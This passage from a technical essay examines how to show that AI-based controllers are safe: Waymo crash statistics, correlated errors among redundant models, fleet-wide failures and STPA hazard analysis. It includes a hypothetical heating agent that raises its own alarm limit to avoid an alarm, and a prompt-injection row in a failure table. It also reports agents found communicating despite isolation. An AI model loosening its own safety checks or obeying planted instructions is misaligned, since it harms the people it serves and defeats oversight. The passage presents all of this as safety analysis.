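| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

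The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the smallest number of miles in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

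Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a robotaxi service. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of those cities. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
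|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The injury estimate also stabilized early. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews the earlier comparisons, reports an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles. A difference of that size takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% difference that Kalra and Paddock assumed.

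The human figures are less certain than Waymo's. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

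The comparison depends on those judgements and on the choice of benchmark. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm.

Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it does not report them separately. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news article, describes at least one death, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. The benchmark counts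 deaths regardless of fault, so this one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in only one, drivers no better than average would have had about a one-in-five chance of doing at least as well.

Some published percentages look better than they are because the samples are small. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the 3/*p* rule, that record rules out a rate above 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so the cars could still be worse than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash rule out a rate above 0.045 per million miles, which is well below the human rate of 0.15.

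Even this record supports only a bound far above the thresholds in the standards. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. With three serious crashes in that time, the 95% confidence upper bound on the crash rate is about 7 in ten million hours, which is 700 times the aviation threshold. The software's true rate of dangerous mistakes may be far lower, since other drivers cause some crashes, but this mileage is not enough to establish that.

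The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a comparison, and it assesses each new release by other means before putting it on the road. The 82% reduction is therefore an average over successive versions, most of which are no longer in use. It also covers only surface streets, in cities with little or no snow.

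### What prior belief can add

Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. Its author and colleagues instead asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence an assessor already has.

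Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate this without inventing a complete set of beliefs. The assessor makes one limited statement, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ, before any driving, that the controller's failure rate is no higher than a design goal of ε. The aim is to show that the rate is within a looser limit, *p*. In the worst case that fits this statement, a good controller fails at exactly ε and a bad one at just above *p*, where it is hardest to catch. After *t* hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

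*C* = θe^(−ε*t*) / (θe^(−ε*t*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pt*)).

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a design goal ten times stricter, the formula gives these test lengths.

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 billion |
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs only about a quarter of the usual 3 billion hours, but that would still take one machine 95,000 years. A more realistic test of 10,000 hours would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.00008%, so, as with the thousand-hour test, nearly all of the final confidence was there at the start.

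The argument then depends on where the 90% came from. It could come from the record of the company's development method. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. But a success here means a product that achieved the required failure rate, and confirming that for a single product takes billions of hours of service. No learned controller has yet been confirmed to achieve that rate.

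The message's author reaches a similar conclusion. Later work by the same group refines the method, for example to allow for changes in the car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove. The method's main benefit is that an assessor must state their prior confidence where others can challenge it.

### Simulating rare events

The other way to stretch evidence is to spend the test on the situations in which failures are likely. Most simulated driving is uneventful and reveals little. In importance sampling, the simulator produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, and the analyst corrects for this afterwards. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of situation *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from *n* simulated trips is

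*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*),

where *w*(*x*) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in a million, and the car then hits the pedestrian one time in a hundred. The collision rate is one in 100 million trips. An analyst who simulated ordinary trips would need 10 billion of them to see a hundred collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If a pedestrian steps out on every simulated trip, the analyst needs only 10,000 trips, a millionth as many, to see a hundred collisions. Each is then counted as a millionth of a collision, because a pedestrian steps out on only one real trip in a million, and the estimated rate is the same.

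Feng and colleagues applied rare-event simulation to driverless cars in 2023. The method saves time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate using their real frequencies. Those frequencies are hard to establish because rare situations have the fewest records. If the correction assumes that pedestrians step out in front of the car on one trip in a million, but they really do so on one in 100,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulated trips will not reveal the error. The simulated pedestrian must also look and move like a real one, or the car may brake in the simulator and not on the road. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous situation that the simulator cannot produce.

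Littlewood and Strigini suggest accounting for such doubts by estimating the probability that an assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. Small doubts about a simulator matter even if the analyst assumes something milder than certain failure. Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong about rare cases and the true rate is 10⁻⁶. The average rate is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation threshold. To keep that contribution within the threshold, the analyst would have to be at least 99.9% sure of the simulator.

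Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to measure their rate of fatal crashes directly, so the company uses simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes of the kind people make. The simulations can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because the reconstructed crashes all came from human driving.

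### Stable designs and long service

These calculations don't explain why airliners have a very good accident record even though nobody tested them for billions of hours before certification. The sociologist John Downer attributes their reliability to stable designs and long service history rather than to tests. Manufacturers change little from one model to the next, so most of the design of today's airliners has already been in service for a very long time.

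Littlewood and Strigini had described how such a process could work, with engineers finding the weak parts of an existing product, redesigning only those, and testing the new parts on their own. They then leave the product in service long enough to build a convincing record before changing it again. Over many rounds, a product of ordinary reliability could become extremely reliable, and its users would have good grounds for trusting it. A component shared by thirty fleets of the size in their example would accumulate the necessary 3 billion hours.

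Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this argument is a general solution, even for mechanical products. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that was not built for it. The effect of a change is even harder to predict in software. Some large programs stopped becoming more reliable after a long history of fixes, because each new fix was as likely to do harm as good. The argument also needs some measure of how similar a new product is to the old ones, and no such measure exists for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to a system that carries out all the pilot's commands by computer, and how anyone would measure the similarity.

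Airliners stayed safe after the large change to computerised flight controls, which suggests that careful development itself contributes to safety. However, the 737 MAX was the latest version of an aeroplane that had been in service for half a century, and that record provided little evidence about the safety of MCAS, a system the older models did not have.

If Downer is right, frequent updates deprive learned controllers of what made airliners trustworthy. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new network every eight weeks. Each version drives 40 million miles, or about 1.6 million hours. Human drivers would cause less than half a death on average over that distance, so the operator would replace each version long before anyone could tell whether it killed fewer people than human drivers do. If a version had no dangerous failures in that time, its record would support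 a claim that its dangerous failure rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Updates also remove known dangers. In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it improved how its cars handle construction sites. Such a change probably makes the cars safer, but miles driven before the change cannot prove that. A developer who wanted a service history like an airliner's would have to leave the network unchanged for years, including any flaws that a newer version would fix.

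As a compromise, the developer could freeze only a separate safety monitor and let it build up an operating record while the network it monitors changes. That record would not carry over perfectly either, because each new network makes different mistakes, which the monitor may never have had to handle.

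## Do redundant models fail independently?

Redundancy might avoid the need for billions of hours of testing. Suppose three separately trained networks watch for pedestrians, the car brakes if any one of them detects a person, and each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three networks miss the same pedestrian one time in a billion. A tester could support each network's figure by testing it on 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, so about 9,000 trials would replace the 3 billion needed to test the combined system directly.

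Copies of one network would not fail independently, because they share the same design flaws. Engineers tried to address this problem in ordinary software with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and a voter compares the outputs. Two such programs controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. The equivalent for learned controllers is to train several networks separately or buy them from different makers.

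The one-in-a-billion figure then depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. To check directly that all three networks miss the same pedestrian only one time in a billion, a tester would need 3 billion pedestrians, the same amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Showing that versions are not independent is much easier, because it takes only a moderate number of joint failures.

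### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to process simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

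Each student received the same specification and 15 worked examples. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results for each input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

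Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If failures were independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

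The students misunderstood the same things without copying from one another, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

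Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. It did not rule out that such a system could still be useful.

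*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in the same data, groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, at the failure rates Knight and Leveson published, the groups would have been more than 600 times as reliable. Some groups were also less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement is no guarantee for any particular system.

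### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a formula. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a job, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This share is the input's difficulty. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

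*P*(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, so the first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The second term is the variance of difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs each have a 0.1 probability of making a version fail, and the other 99% never do. One version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. The variance in failure probability across inputs accounts for 99% of this joint failure rate.

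This is because an input that one network gets wrong is likely to be a hard one. If one network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is probably on an unlit road, where the next network is likely to have trouble too. In the example, the second version fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but on one in ten of the inputs that the first version gets wrong.

The table below assumes that the system fails only if all its versions fail, as with the networks that can each trigger the brakes. In every column, a single version fails on one input in 1,000.

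| Versions | All inputs equally hard | 1% of inputs, each defeating a version with probability 0.1 | 0.1% of inputs, each defeating every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| 7 | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ |

Eckhardt and Lee worked out a similar case for majority voting. In their example, a single version fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible versions to fail. Their model required 17 versions to bring the probability of a majority failing below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently.

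Adding versions to a majority vote helps only on inputs that most versions get right. If more than half of the possible versions would get an input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong, just as a larger poll is more likely to reflect the majority opinion.

The model describes averages over all the programs that teams might write, so two particular programs could have faults in different places and never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can rarely estimate θ(*x*), because that would take a large number of separately developed programs. Estimating it is somewhat easier for learned models, since a developer can train dozens of networks for far less than it costs to hire dozens of programming teams. The developer could then measure which test images many of the networks get wrong, but would still learn nothing about hard inputs missing from the test set.

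### When diversity is deliberate

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

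*P*(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independence would predict.

A car could have one network that processes camera images and another that processes laser measurements. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard for each network, and each misses its hard ones with probability 0.1. If no pedestrian is hard for both, the two networks never miss the same person. But a camera has trouble in the dark, and black surfaces absorb laser light, so a person in a black coat on an unlit road may be hard for both. If a tenth of the camera network's hard cases are also hard for the laser network, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000, ten times as many as if they failed independently. To match the rate for independent failures,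 no more than one in a hundred of the camera network's hard cases can also be hard for the laser network.

Using different sensors can help a great deal, but the benefit depends on how much their failures overlap, which has to be measured. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the two universities' programs in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

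The theoretical case for diversity is also less clear when versions vote than when any one of them can act alone. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best design of a two-out-of-three system. Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods can do worse in such a system than one method used three times.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worthwhile. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Separately written programs don't protect against such mistakes if every team receives the same wrong requirement. Similarly, having different teams train networks doesn't protect against wrong labels if every team uses images with the same wrong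 labels.

Giving identical copies slightly different inputs is a cheaper form of diversity. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 1986 experiment on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The probability of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A network that misses a pedestrian because of a reflection might therefore succeed on an image taken a few centimetres to the side, but a network that does not recognise wheelchairs would probably fail again.

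### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Guidance for AI in safety systems is more optimistic about independent training. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists N-version programming among the forms of redundancy for neural networks. It describes the method as training several models independently, such that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". This would be a sensible goal for a developer, but it conflicts with most of the available measurements as a prediction of what independent training achieves.

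These measurements come mainly from language models, because many makers offer them and researchers can give them all the same questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 were wrong on 160 of them. If each model had missed three-quarters of the questions at random, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been less than one. A few of the 160 may have had a wrong answer key, but that would not explain why the models often chose different wrong answers.

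In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

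Those percentages matter for designs that compare two outputs and stop the machine if they differ. Swedish State Railways used this idea for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if two programs disagreed. When both outputs are wrong, a comparator detects the error only if they are wrong in different ways. If two models controlled a machine and behaved as in the smaller set, the comparator would miss about 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

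Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more correlated errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came to the same conclusion using a different measure. They started from error consistency, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree most of the time anyway:

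*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, *k* is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected with independent errors.

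If two models each fail on a small share *p* of inputs, the formula implies that both fail on the same input about *k* × *p* of the time, unless *k* is close to zero. So *k* has nearly the same effect as the beta factor for redundant valves. If *p* is one in 1,000 and *k* is 0.5, both models fail on about one input in 2,000, so adding the second model only halves the failure probability.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and includes the models' stated probabilities. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

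Knight and Leveson had suggested that such a pattern may arise because testing and debugging remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many programmers make. If the same is true of AI models, buying the best model from each of two companies reduces how often each one fails but increases the share of failures they have in common.

The similarity also weakens designs in which one model checks another's commands. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and each grader gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. If a factory uses one language model to approve another's valve commands, the checker may approve a wrong command because it would have made the same mistake.

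### Newer models and the value of voting

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent ones also share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems and 23 underlying models, and asked each model to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

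On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. More than one program failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Changing the maker or the language often did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

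Most of these failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered only because the test used limited-precision arithmetic.

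Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this drop as strong evidence that the method is useful in practice.

The improvement looks less general on closer inspection. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the failures of single programs, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. At the 95th percentile, where the common geometry mistake dominates, voting reduced the number of failures only from 429 to 419. Of the 11,844 groups without failures, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed on their own, so voting in those groups could not have failed. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually bad program but does little about a mistake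 that many programs share.

Voting can also be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best single model answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3%. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This figure applies to a design in which any one network can trigger the brakes, and such a design gains more than a vote does. However, all 15 were wrong together on about one question in 60. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only one question in about 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. A car with 15 such networks would also brake whenever any of them raised a false alarm.

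None of these experiments involved a physical machine, and networks for cameras or robot arms may share fewer mistakes than language models do. Eckhardt and Lee's argument still applies, because fog, darkness and unusual objects are harder than clear views for any network that uses a camera. Anyone who claims that two such networks fail independently needs measurements of how often they fail together.

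### What a second model can be shown to add

ISO/IEC's report is more cautious elsewhere than in its sentence on independent training. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data or sensors. It also suggests that developers who rely on redundancy use simulation to show that the networks have no common-cause failures.

A tester can collect such evidence efficiently by testing the second network on the first one's mistakes. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails on those same inputs. Suppose the camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car records laser data at the same time. After about 30,000 pedestrians, the tester has 30 that the camera network missed. If the laser network detected all 30, the tester can be 95% confident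 that it misses no more than about one in ten of the pedestrians the camera network misses. This supports a claim that both networks miss the same pedestrian at most about once in 10,000.

To support a failure rate of one in a million, the tester would need 3,000 pedestrians that the first network missed, and therefore about 3 million pedestrians in total, as many as a direct test of the whole system would take. A practical amount of testing can show that a second network makes the system ten times safer, and perhaps a hundred times, but not the thousand times that multiplying the two failure rates would give.

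A simulator could produce 3,000 hard cases quickly, with the usual doubt about whether they resemble the real ones.

### A fleet is a set of copies

The previous examples concern several models in one machine. A manufacturer may instead install one model in thousands of machines. Every copy then has the same flaws, but the copies usually meet difficult situations at different times, so their failures are spread out. When one event puts all of them in the same difficult situation, they can fail together.

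On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of traffic lights out.

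SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports in its account of a public hearing that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Nothing in the cars had broken, and Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before going. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. A rule that makes one car pause now and then is harmless when a single traffic light fails, but in a large power cut it can make a whole fleet pause at the same time.

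An average failure rate per car does not show whether cars fail together. Suppose each of 1,500 cars in a city stalls for one hour every five years. If the stalls are independent, usually no car is stalled, and two are rarely stalled at once. If a power cut causes all the stalls, the average per car is the same, but all 1,500 cars block the streets in the same hour. A probability threshold per vehicle per hour does not distinguish between these cases.

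The stalled cars had also done what a designer would normally want from a machine that cannot determine what to do. Standing still is safe for one car in most places, but here it was not safe for the patient waiting for the ambulance. Whether a state is safe can therefore depend on how many machines are in it, which an analysis of a single car will not show.

Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet, which can also give every car the same new flaw. Operators can test an update on a few cars first, but they would probably not find a flaw that appears only during a power cut.

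Language-model agents in factories would have a similar weakness if many of them ran on the same model. A change by the model's maker could alter how all of them respond to an instruction, even in plants whose owners believe they have nothing in common. Copies can also influence one another. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated software agents had been communicating.

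### A regulator that assumes dependence

Nuclear regulators faced this problem when plants began to replace hard-wired protection systems with computers. One flaw in software shared by all the redundant channels could disable the whole system just when the reactor needs to shut down. In its 1993 decision on staff paper SECY-93-087, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of assuming that the channels might not fail independently, rather than asking plant owners to prove that they do.

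Under that policy, an applicant assumes that a common-cause failure of the digital system coincides with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. The applicant may use realistic assumptions for the rest of the plant instead of worst-case ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function or another function that protects the reactor. The applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable this backup too. The backup may have a lower safety grade if its quality is good enough for the job. The main control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system.

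In May 2023, the NRC expanded the policy in its decision on a later paper, SECY-22-0076. Applicants must still assess common-cause failures, but they may now use risk estimates to show how much protection each failure requires. Where the risk is low enough, they can justify measures other than a diverse backup. This gives designers more freedom, but they again need a credible failure probability, which is easier to provide for a simple digital controller than for a neural network.

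The 1993 approach doesn't require an estimate of how often redundant networks fail together. An engineer who applied it to the three pedestrian networks would still count them as protection against a broken camera or a failed chip. For recognition mistakes, the engineer would assume that the three together have the same miss rate as a single network, one in 1,000. To reach one in a billion, the car would also need a system that works differently from the networks and stops the car in all but one in a million of the cases they miss.

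## What counts as a single fault in an agent that takes instructions and calls tools?

A regulator can simply assume that a reactor protection system fails to do its job, because the system has only one job and a short list of inputs. That is harder with an agent, which has many jobs and no fixed list of inputs. The initiating fault may occur without any part breaking. It may be an ambiguous instruction, a misread photograph, an out-of-date document, a misleading reply from a tool, a sentence that an attacker has planted where the agent will find it, or a new version of the model that the maker installed without telling anyone.

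### A scalding shower with nothing broken

Suppose an agent runs the heating plant of a care home. The plant also supplies the showers through a mixing valve, which blends hot water from the boiler with cold. The showers have no temperature limiters of their own. Once a week, at three in the morning, staff lock the showers and the plant flushes the pipes with water at 60 °C to kill bacteria.

Residents complain that the showers are cool. A visiting technician measures the water at 90 °F (32 °C), decides it should be 110 °F (43 °C), and writes in the maintenance log, "Showers cool, raise supply by 20 degrees."

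1. The agent reads the log. All its tools use Celsius, so it takes the note to mean 20 °C.
2. It requests the current temperature. The sensor correctly returns 32 °C, and the agent sets itself a target of 52 °C.
3. A high-temperature alarm would sound at 48 °C. The agent has permission to change alarm settings, so it raises the limit to 55 °C to avoid a false alarm.
4. It commands the mixing valve to deliver water at 52 °C. The valve accepts any target up to 60 °C because of the weekly flush.
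5. The valve moves as commanded, the sensor confirms 52 °C, and the agent records the job as complete.
6. At seven in the morning, a resident steps into a shower hot enough to scald.

The sensor, the valve, the alarm and the computer all worked as built. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the general case, in which every component of a control loop works properly but conditions around it still lead to an unsafe command. An analyst applying the aviation rule on single failures would find no failure to start from, because under the FAA's definitions the missing unit is a mechanic's error and the agent's guess is at most a design error.

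The missing unit is the initiating fault, but the resident was harmed only because the agent also guessed wrongly, could change the alarm and could request 60 °C at any hour. It is more useful to count the agent's misunderstanding and every command that follows from it as a single fault. The valve command and the new alarm limit came from the same mistake, so it would be wrong to multiply probabilities as if the alarm were an independent barrier.

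### Trying to finish the table

A failure modes and effects table for the pressurised tank needed only five rows. The same exercise for the heating plant begins like this.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Failure rate from field records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | Showers too hot | Yes |
| Mixing valve | Sticks | Temperature stays as it was | Yes |
| Maintenance note | Gives no unit | Showers at 52 °C instead of 43 °C | No |
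| Maintenance note | Describes pipework that a plumber has since changed | Agent adjusts the wrong valve | No |
| Photograph of a dial | Glare hides a digit | Agent starts from the wrong temperature | No |
| Valve's reply | Gives the requested temperature, not the measured one | Agent does not notice an error | No |
| Supplier's document | Contains an instruction planted by an attacker | Any command the agent can send | No |
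| Language model | Maker replaces it overnight | Same note now leads to a different command | No |

The first two rows could come from a parts catalogue, but no catalogue lists the ways a sentence can mislead. The technician might have written "the other valve", copied a note from a different building, or left a question that the agent took for an instruction. Each of these needs its own row, and the table will need more rows as other technicians write different notes.

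The third column is also a problem because a planted instruction could lead to any sequence of commands, whereas a stuck valve has one or two effects. With 20 tools and ten steps, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences, not counting the settings the agent can choose for each tool. The last row can also change the others, because the new model may handle missing units well but misread dates.

The analyst could list only failures of function, as aviation analysts do for complex chips. The agent's list would then have one entry, "sends a wrong command". That list is complete, but its one entry has no known failure rate. To estimate the rate, the analyst would need to know how often technicians leave out units, how often documents are out of date, and how the agent responds to each.

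### Starting from the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that starts from commands instead of broken parts. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and its handbook is by John Thomas and Nancy Leveson, who also ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines four steps:

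1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways a command can go wrong. Applied to hot-water commands in the care home, it gives the following.

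| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent never starts the weekly flush, and bacteria multiply |
| Incorrect | It requests 52 °C instead of 43 °C |
| Mistimed | It starts the flush at seven in the morning |
| Wrong order | It heats the water before staff have locked the showers |
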